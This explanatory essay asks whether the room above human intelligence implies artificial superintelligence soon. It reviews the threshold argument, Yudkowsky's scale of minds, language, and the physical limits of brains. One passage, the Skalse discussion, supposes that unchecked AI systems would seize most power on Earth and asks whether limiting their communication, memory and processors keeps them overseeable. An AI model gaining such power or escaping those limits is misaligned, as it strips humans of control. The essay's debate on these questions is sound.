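# Does the room above human intelligence mean that artificial superintelligence will come soon?

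## What is the argument for early superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that somebody will build one, and some of them think it could happen within a few years. Part of their case is that humans are near the bottom of the range of possible minds, barely clever enough to have started a civilization, with a great deal of room above them. "Room above human level" here means the distance between the best human performance and the best performance that physics, mathematics and available information allow. If that distance is large and AI is already close to human level, it can seem odd to expect progress to stop there.

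### Intelligence, human level and superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence by two abilities, predicting what will happen and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about some outcome. Like most writers in this debate, they don't use the word to mean what an IQ test measures. The stock market predicts company earnings tolerably well, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard toward checkmate better than any person can. The definition covers both, even though neither works anything like a brain inside.

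A more formal measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written largely at Google DeepMind with Legg and Hutter among its authors, lean on it. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer program can describe. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect on that task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more: one whose description is ten bits longer carries about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can work out the sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it for orientation. What they take from it is the idea of a continuum on which the human score is one point among many. (That the formula has no special mark at human level does not, of course,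 show that engineering has no obstacle there.)

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the same supplement, that intelligence is not a single number and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They reply that animal intelligence is not a single number either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. The concession matters most for present-day AI, whose abilities researchers call jagged because they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

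Jaggedness makes "human-level AI", or AGI, hard to define. It means an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, so the definition depends heavily on which person is used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues choose the median human. They add that the first AGI in this sense will be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

Definitions of superintelligence differ even more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that clearly outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an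 intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that people care about.

Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, compare ASI to something like the scientific community. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it finishes sooner, say in a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could win any contest by first building an ASI and giving it the problem.

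So two people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may be defining it differently. An AI that easily beat the best living specialist in every field would meet Bostrom's definition but might still achieve less than a whole research field working for a decade. But the higher standard might not take much longer to reach. Software can be copied exactly, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That depends on how well the copies divide up work, which the same report treats as an open research question.

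### The argument in five steps

Few authors set the whole argument out in order. Put together from their writings, it runs like this:

1. Possible intelligence extends far above human level. Two questions test this: why anyone should think human intelligence is near the bottom of the possible range, and how far above human level intelligence can go.
2. Engineers are free of limits that bound evolution. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives slow neurons and the width of the primate birth canal as examples. Here it matters which limits machines really escape, and whether evolution shows that building intelligence is easy.
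3. Nothing special stops or slows AI at human level. The evidence to look at is how quickly AI has crossed the range of human ability in particular fields, and whether learning from human work holds it at human level.
4. AI is at or near human level now and is improving fast. Besides the present state of the technology, this raises the question of how fast AI could improve after passing the best humans.
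5. So superintelligence may come soon. The test is whether room above human level, together with the other premises, supports any conclusion about time.

The claims about possible minds and about evolution concern what can exist, and would be equally true whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2328. Only the third and fourth steps of the argument bear on timing. A reader can accept that the range of possible minds is vast and still doubt that current methods will get far into it.

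The third step is often the claim that it would be a coincidence if AI's limits fell near human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI will meet limits, but deny that these will "conveniently" fall close to the human range. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, and expect the ceiling to come from diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling up computation. The argument is persuasive if the obstacles have nothing to do with people, but weaker if they do. For example, a system that learned everything from human writing might level off near human ability for that reason, which would not be a coincidence.

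### How developers train AI and how researchers measure it

The fourth step rests on measurements that take some vocabulary to explain. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how a model is trained. The weights start out random, and the outputs are useless. Each time the model turns an input into an output, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts each of the billions of weights, according to whether it raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably good. Engineers design the procedure but do not choose the weights, and they understand rather little of what the finished weights do.

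Language models are first trained to predict human-written text. Later stages of training include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have recently begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers they can check. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers also combine many benchmarks. They use the results of models that took several of them to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is one such scale.

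Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, or compute. Over the range researchers have observed, a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the error by about the same proportion. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. For example, the compute needed to train a model to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognized objects in photographs, has fallen about threefold a year since then.

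Effective compute combines these sources of growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

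Even an accurate estimate of effective compute would not tell us how fast ability grows. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times more compute than the last, tenfold growth in compute each year produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these holds, or whether the answer is somewhere in between. MIRI expects superintelligence fairly soon, but is more critical of using compute to predict ability. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that scaling laws track quantities that reveal little of practical importance about what a system can do, and that attempts to match some amount of compute to "human-level intelligence" are almost pure speculation.

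As of late 2026, AI systems have settled open problems in mathematics, including one about the equations of fluid flow. They have translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they have found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that let users gain privileges they shouldn't have, and have drafted fixes. Genewein and colleagues list these achievements, but also report that current models have trouble learning continually from experience, handling very long tasks and planning robustly. They judge the models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The claim that AI is "at or near" human level is therefore easy to defend for mathematics and programming, but harder for a job that takes months to learn through practice.

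### Who has claimed what

The idea predates the evidence for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 statement that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up that research further. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent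 machine within the twentieth century.

That prediction failed, but its failure does not refute the mechanism, because Good had made separate claims about how fast machines would move beyond human level and when that would begin. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made both kinds of claim again in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He had little doubt that machines more intelligent than people would follow shortly after machines equal to them, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based those years largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom likewise got his date, the first third of the twenty-first century, by estimating the brain's processing power, extrapolating computer speeds until they matched it, and asking how soon the software would follow.

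Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of minds that continues far beyond them. This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't imply a date. Bostrom's 2014 book made a similar claim about humanity's low position and gave a separate chapter to how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, makes a strong claim that this transition would be fast. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

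Yudkowsky and Soares are the writers readers most readily associate with the view that superintelligence is possible and close, but they do not infer a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of their supplement, they count the timing of dangerous AI among the things that are hard to predict. They compare the problem to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They write that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is ten years away or one breakthrough away.

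MIRI as an institution does offer a guess about timing. In a note that cites remarks from October 2024, it says its researchers would not be surprised if ASI arrived within two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. It bases this on recent progress, the money and talent flowing into the field, and Yudkowsky's hunch that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MIRI discusses the room above human level separately, when it argues that self-improving AI could end up vastly beyond the human range before diminishing returns stop it. That argument is about how far the process might go, so the guess about timing has to rest on other evidence.

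Genewein and colleagues are even more cautious. They say that continued acceleration over the next years "cannot be ruled out", and that it depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of further research. They warn that it is difficult to measure which is growing faster early in the process.

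## Why think human intelligence is near the bottom of the possible range?

Civilization is very young by evolutionary standards, and several writers take this as a sign that humans are only just intelligent enough to develop it. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says that they filled that niche because they got there first, and that they are in no sense optimally adapted to it.

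### The threshold argument

The threshold argument behind that remark assumes that starting a civilization takes some minimum of ability, and that evolution raises ability slowly compared with the speed at which a capable species builds things. A line of apes whose descendants became slightly more intelligent every hundred thousand years would at some point pass the minimum. Within a few thousand years they would have farms, then cities, then philosophers who ask how intelligent they are, and evolution would have had no time to make them noticeably more intelligent. If a lower level had been enough, a less intelligent ancestor would have built the cities and asked that question instead.

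*How intelligent are we?*, an essay on the blog Technically Exists, gives some rough dates. Turning rat-like brains into chimp-like ones took about 50 million years and major changes in structure. Getting from there to human brains took about 5 million years and only minor changes. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and writing perhaps 5,000. If ability had risen at a steady rate through those 5 million years, the period since farming began would account for about a quarter of one percent of the increase. The real rate surely varied, but it would have to have varied enormously for that share to be large.

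All this places humans near the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, but it doesn't show how high intelligence can go. The first aeroplanes flew at close to the lowest speed that would keep them in the air, because their builders improved them gradually until one got off the ground. Nobody could have worked out from that speed whether the fastest aeroplane would reach 60 miles an hour or 2,000.

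Bostrom also claims that there is no reason to suppose that humans have reached the best that a biological brain can do. Technically Exists adds that it would be an odd coincidence if the least intelligence that can start a civilization were also the most that physics allows. That seems right, since the two limits have no obvious connection. But it only shows that there is some room above human intelligence, and that room could be small.

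The argument also depends on intelligence having risen gradually, because a species that got its intelligence in one large jump could land well above the minimum. The fossil record suggests a gradual rise, at least in brain size. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) reports that brains more than tripled in size over the last few million years. Yudkowsky, in a 2013 summary headed *New report*, takes this growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable to our ancestors, presumably because the wiring was improving. If he is right, the returns to larger brains showed no sign of diminishing as brains grew. But brain size is a crude measure of ability, and a jump in ability might not show in fossil skulls.

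### What were people waiting for?

*Homo sapiens* appeared perhaps 300,000 years ago and spent about 96 percent of the time since then without farms or towns. If people had brains like ours all that time, civilization began long after they were intelligent enough for it, and something other than intelligence must have determined when it began.

*How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum essay that checks the threshold argument against archaeology, points to climate and food to explain the rise of cities. A city needs food that can be stored for several years, which in practice means grasses with large seeds, such as wheat and barley. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had an unusually wide choice of these grasses, and its long dry season suited them. Its climate became stable about 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last glacial period. Storage then improved in steps, from crude stone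 pits around 9500 BCE to buildings with raised floors and sealed ceramic containers by 6000 BCE, which could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years. Ur grew from a trading village in 4000 BCE to the heart of a city-state a thousand years later, and none of these developments required people to become more intelligent.

However, people lived through an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, without farming. The essay's explanation is that a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let humans make a fatty acid that the brain needs from a wider range of foods, so they could leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa. This explanation is weak because it might account for why nobody farmed the Fertile Crescent in the earlier period, but not why nobody farmed beside the lakes. So it is still possible that humans became somewhat more intelligent between the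 two warm periods.

Still, the history of farming in the Americas makes it unlikely that such a gain determined when farming began. The ancestors of Native Americans lost contact with Eurasia before anyone farmed, and their descendants took up farming independently, within a few thousand years of the end of the glacial period. It would be strange for two separate populations to evolve past the same threshold at nearly the same time. More probably, both had passed it before they separated, and began farming only once the climate allowed it.

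They may also have needed more knowledge first. Many animals learn from one another, and some groups have traditions that their neighbors lack. But only humans seem to have cumulative culture, in which someone improves a tool or a practice, others copy the improvement, and later people improve it again. The 2018 paper *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* calls this a leading candidate for the key to human success, after researchers found toolmaking and other supposedly unique traits in other species.

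The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates what accumulated culture can do with the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but cyanide does serious harm over the years even in amounts too small to taste. Cooks who follow custom avoid this harm, but a clever cook who tasted the result and dropped the tedious steps would slowly poison the family. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a 2020 paper, retells the example and draws the general lesson that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, produces things no lone genius could invent.

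If this is right, people 100,000 years ago could have been as clever as people today but had too little to build on. There is some evidence that population size matters. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, although earlier tests had given conflicting results. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) puts more weight on hunter-gatherers' frequent moves between camps and their cooperation with people outside their families.

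Critics think the theory claims too much. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, a 2017 paper, two classic studies that others cite as proof of growing complexity show only that notable contributions to science became more frequent and that inventions build on earlier inventions. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, from 2024, describes a large gap between the simple copying rules in most models and the scale of what human societies have built. Copying matters a great deal, but nobody has shown that copying and time are enough to produce what those societies built.

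The long wait before civilization weakens the threshold argument only a little if *Homo sapiens* was the first species able to build one. Three hundred thousand years is 6 percent of the 5 million, so if intelligence rose at a steady rate, humans would still be just above the minimum. The argument is weaker if earlier species also had the ability and lacked only the opportunity. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, based on stone tools that are very hard to learn to make without help. If the ability to build a civilization is as old as the earlier date, as much as 15 percent of the rise in intelligence came after the threshold. Some researchers date cumulative culture to the first widespread stone tools, 2.6 million years ago, which would raise that share to about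 half. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes that date, on the ground that an individual could have worked out such simple techniques alone. All these figures are upper bounds, because starting a civilization takes much more than the ability to teach others to make a hand axe.

### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

None of this measures how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky tries to convey it with a drawing in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The drawing puts the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line, just past a mouse and a chimpanzee, whereas he says people in everyday life put the two men at opposite ends.

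Yudkowsky gives two kinds of reason. The first is that all human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the differences between them are small adjustments compared with what separates either of them from a chimpanzee. The second is that the human brain is bad at work it did not evolve for. He thinks evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and he compares Einstein's use of it for physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. Despite its trillions of connections, the brain needs all its concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, and it is prone to systematic errors of judgment.

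The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that it looked wrong to him and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers and expected those at the right-hand end. He also admitted that reasoning from such stories is a fallacy.

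I think Hofstadter had a point, or at least that the drawing cannot answer him, because the line has no units. Chess shows what units would look like. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. In Yudkowsky's 2025 fable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player fancies a 40 percent chance against a master rated 2400, which would require a rating of about 2330. He insists that no single number can sum up a player like him. A neighbor replies that ratings predict results anyway, because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third.

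That is a good answer for chess, but no similar contest compares mice, chimpanzees and physicists, so the spacing on Yudkowsky's line depends on what we choose to measure. Einstein belongs beside the village idiot if we measure anatomy, but if we measure contributions to physics, he belongs where Hofstadter put him and the village idiot is level with the mouse.

Scott Alexander, who had at first found the drawing convincing, ran into this problem on his blog Slate Star Codex when he looked for numbers. One candidate is the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Raw brain volume doesn't support the drawing either. In a sample of 46 men,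 it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters. That spread of 450 is nearly as wide as the gap of about 550 between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brain.

So Alexander took seriously the possibility that humans are far beyond every other animal and also differ enormously among themselves. He imagined a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. These numbers are made up, but they fit what he knew roughly as well as Yudkowsky's drawing does. If they were right, AI could take a long time to get from ordinary human ability to the best, but they don't imply a ceiling above Einstein. Alexander thought that if evolution had taken humans so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, that would suggest intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

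Katja Grace goes after the argument from brain design itself. Suppose, she writes in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), that you own a yard full of rocket cars. They look alike, but some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. It would be a mistake to conclude that your own homemade car, once it reaches a crawl, will soon be rocketing along. The slow cars in the yard are fast cars with something broken, such as a leaking fuel tank, and nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into them. Likewise, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the village idiot has Einstein's design with more faults in it. Similar brains then tell us nothing about how hard it is to design a better one. (A dead brain, she notes, is also very like a living one.)

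Grace disputes the idea that AI will pass quickly through the human range, which is a claim about speed. When a reader suggested that the same similarity at least shows that greatly superhuman intelligence is possible, she did not see how it would. She does think AI far beyond human ability is likely, but for other reasons.

I find human error the stronger half of Yudkowsky's case. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second. The brain may be in the same position, since it can judge the flight of a ball in an instant but struggles with two-digit multiplication. If so, bad arithmetic is evidence that people do mathematics and science with a small and awkwardly arranged part of the brain's computing power, not that the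 brain is a weak computer overall. That supports the argument nearly as well, because a machine built for those tasks would have room to surpass the best human even if it had no more raw power than a brain.

### Was language a one-time gain?

Both arguments rely on the distance between humans and other animals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) gives one statement of the common view in order to challenge it. On this view, human intelligence works on essentially all kinds of problems, whereas a bat's echolocation or a bird's navigation works on only one. That generality let humans settle every continent. If a modest change to an ape's brain made such a large difference, another modest change might make as large a difference again.

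In *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post he labels as free speculation, Joar Skalse argues that humans having been to space when apes haven't is poor evidence about individual intelligence. He points out that only humans have complex language. People who can exchange complicated ideas and teach them to their children would have a huge advantage even if each of them were no better at solving problems than a chimpanzee. It would not surprise Skalse if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it.

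Skalse hypothesizes that humans have an inborn capacity for language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times. He thinks this roughly fits the observations. On this view, most of the gap between humans and other primates comes from language, which a species can gain only once. Skalse would still expect AI to end up quite a bit more intelligent than people, but perhaps as "AI geniuses" rather than "AI gods".

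The direct evidence on how language affects intelligence is poor. Skalse first cited children who grew up among animals, and a reader replied that such cases are badly documented or involve children who may have had developmental disabilities. The best-known case of language deprivation is Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never acquired a first language. At 14 she had an estimated mental age of between five and eight. But she had also been severely abused and had almost nothing to occupy her mind, so nobody can tell what the lack of language did by itself. Skalse accepts this, and says the argument needs only the weaker claim that language is a great advantage, whether or not it makes anyone cleverer.

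Archaeology makes a sudden arrival of language less likely. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reviews evidence that later stone tools required more complex sequences of actions than the earliest ones, somewhat as a sentence needs grammar, and that making them activates parts of the brain involved in language. The two skills may have grown together over a very long time. That would undermine the idea that language arrived in a single step, but it wouldn't give us more reason to expect a similar gain again, because a gain can take a million years and still happen only once. I think another reader made the better objection, which is that communication is itself something brains do. A monkey would presumably not learn calculus even if it had a perfect channel for receiving lessons.

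The reader who made the most important reply accepted nearly all of Skalse's argument, but argued that if humans owe their position to passing on knowledge, machines should be far better at it. Training a student to the level of an outstanding scientist takes decades and usually fails, whereas a program that has reached that level can be copied without any training. Two programs might also be able to merge what they know, though the reader acknowledged that merging, unlike copying, would take extra work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, likewise lists copying and, for some kinds of AI, shared memories among the advantages of digital minds. The reader ended by applying the threshold argument to language. Humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, since otherwise they would have taken off sooner.

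Skalse agrees about the copying, and thinks that in every plausible scenario unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth. But he thinks the source of their advantage matters, because people could stop near-human systems from communicating freely, or limit their memory and processors, and still get useful work out of them. His critic replied that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of humans is as hard to oversee as a single brilliant AI.

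However, adding more minds may not be enough to make a group that capable. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb what its members find. Others answered that the easy discoveries had already been made. On either explanation, important advances did not increase in proportion to the number of scientists, and copies of an AI could have the same problem.

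Skalse thinks the question for individual minds is how close the brain's methods are to the best possible for a given amount of data and computing power. Human researchers certainly miss things. A reader gave the example of ReLU, a very simple function used inside neural networks. A paper in *Nature* showed its value in 2000, but researchers ignored it for about a decade, and by 2015 nearly everyone was using it. A better mind would presumably have noticed its value at once.

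Skalse was not convinced that human intelligence is near the bottom of the possible range. No computer can, in general, find the simplest explanation for a body of data (the K in Legg and Hutter's formula), and the work required for even restricted versions of the problem appears to grow exponentially with their size. Any reasoner with finite resources therefore has to skim most of what it sees, and will overlook things that seem obvious afterwards. Human performance may be respectable compared with what anyone could compute, even if it is abysmal compared with what the information would allow in principle. If much of the gap between humans and apes is due to language, that gap is also much weaker evidence than it once seemed that better methods get vastly more out of similar hardware.

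## Which limits on evolved brains do machines escape?

Machines can run on hardware unlike the brain's, so they can escape many of its limits. A brain must fit inside a skull, run on the energy in its owner's food and grow from a single cell, and natural selection could produce it only through a line of ancestors who all survived. But machines have drawbacks of their own, and some apparent defects of the brain may be side effects of something useful.

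### Food, birth and wiring

The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*. In newborns it accounts for 60 percent of metabolism. An adult brain uses about 20 watts, or some 400 kilocalories a day, which is the energy in five slices of bread. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a larger brain had to help them get the extra food it needed. A data center's owner can buy more power, and one rack of servers can draw 20 kilowatts, as much as a thousand brains.

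Birth sets another limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also has to suit walking upright. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that caesarean sections have partly removed this constraint. It is unclear how much the limit reduces human intelligence. They put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.33, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ability between people, but we can't infer from this what a brain of twice the size could do.

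A much larger brain would also be limited by slow signals and bulky wiring. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 100 meters a second, and the thinnest at about one. In fibers with an insulating sheath, speed is proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the cross-sectional area. White matter, which is mostly such fibers, already fills nearly half the brain. Even on the fastest fibers, a signal would take a second to cross a brain 100 meters wide. Light in an optical cable covers that distance in half a microsecond. Network equipment adds delays, but a computer the size of a building can still work as one machine.

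### Clock speed and thinking speed

Neurons are slow too. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a neuron in the cortex typically fires only a few times a second. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times the rate of even a neuron firing 200 times a second.

This doesn't mean a machine thinks ten million times faster. A circuit does only a small step in one cycle, such as part of multiplying two numbers, while the brain does an enormous number of small steps at once. Zheng and Meister put the brain at about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections between them. If each neuron fires a few times a second, several hundred trillion signals cross those connections every second.

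Total work per second is therefore a fairer comparison, and on that measure the gap nearly disappears. *Artificial Stupidity* cites one estimate that replicating everything a human does would take 10^14 operations a second, and another that the brain performs at most 10^17. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 simple operations a second. One chip might therefore be ten times faster than a brain or a hundred times slower. Researchers also dispute how efficiently the brain uses its operations.

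Language models produce words far more slowly than their chips' clock speed might suggest. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to work through all the layers of the model in order. A model that writes 100 tokens a second on 2-gigahertz chips uses 20 million clock cycles per token. It still writes about 75 words a second, while a person giving a talk says fewer than three. At nearly thirty times the speaker's speed, the model could produce a year of continuous talk in about two weeks.

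Even this overstates the advantage on hard problems. A model that tries ten wrong approaches before it finds the right one has used up much of its lead, and a chemical reaction takes as long for an AI as for a person. Extra chips let a model explore several approaches at once, but they don't help with steps that have to come one after another.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also tried to measure how fast a whole person processes information. They measured how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can settle each second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

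An expert typist manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The rate is therefore

2 words/second × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/second

Finger speed does not seem to limit how fast people process information. In one memory sport, contestants study a shuffled deck of cards and later recall the order. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorized one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

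Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who had no part in the study, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, however, he called the argument "pretty airtight". The exact figure is less certain. The measurements Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with speech listed at both 13 and 39. Ten is best read as an order of magnitude, which is precise enough for explaining why the senses take in a hundred million times more information than people use.

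A low rate of output does not mean poor thinking, though. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. A machine could beat both of them within the same limit, and a machine that output thousands of bits a second could still play badly.

The more important limit may be that people consciously pursue only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. Working memory is also small. The psychologist George Miller's classic estimate is seven items, give or take two. A computer can search many lines of play at once and keep them all in memory.

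More computing power helps only if someone knows how to turn it into the ability in question. Zheng and Meister therefore go too far when they conclude, simply because computing power doubles every two years, that machines will clearly excel at any task people now do.

### What natural selection could not try

When someone proposes improving a human trait, Bostrom and Sandberg ask why we have not already evolved that way. If the change is good and easy, natural selection should have produced it. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes, but the question is just as useful for AI.

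Some limits no longer apply because circumstances have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but it could easily get enough energy now. In other cases, people want something that natural selection did not favor. Mathematical talent may have done little for our ancestors' chances of raising children, so an engineer can hope to improve on evolution at mathematics without being the better designer overall. Engineers may also have materials that living things lack. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal has a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip in its head. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution about this last reason, since evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with modern ones.

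Natural selection also cannot favor a harmful change because it would help later. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with the appendix. People would probably have been better off without one, since it easily becomes infected, and the infection could kill before surgery was available. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often, so shrinking it gradually would have made each generation worse off, and it stayed. An engineer can discard a design and start again, and can work through years of bad prototypes if someone funds them.

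Because evolution modifies what already exists, old structures end up doing new jobs. Zheng and Meister suggest that this explains why we think about one thing at a time. The first brains probably steered small sea creatures toward food. Such an animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it gains nothing from weighing several routes in parallel. Human thought may have taken over the same machinery. Memory champions, for instance, typically learn a list of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighborhood and leaving the items along the way. The idea is plausible, but Zheng and Meister acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the brain's circuits enforce the restriction.

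### When a limit is a trade-off

Some of the brain's limits look more like compromises than accidents. Take concentration. Suppose a task yields a total payoff F(t) after t seconds, with each second yielding less than the one before, and that switching to another task of the same kind takes T seconds. The best time to switch, t*, satisfies

F′(t*) = F(t*) / (t* + T)

The best time to move on is when your rate of progress on the current task falls to your average rate, counting the time lost in switching. If F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and switching takes five seconds, that happens after about three seconds. More concentration is therefore better only up to a point, and someone who stayed for twenty seconds would get less than half as much done overall.

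Drugs that increase concentration seem to show this pattern. In an experiment that Randall, Shneerson and File published in 2005, the stimulant modafinil improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. Memory may involve a compromise too. The psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognizing faces because he noticed every change of expression. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that forgetting details helps people see what matters.

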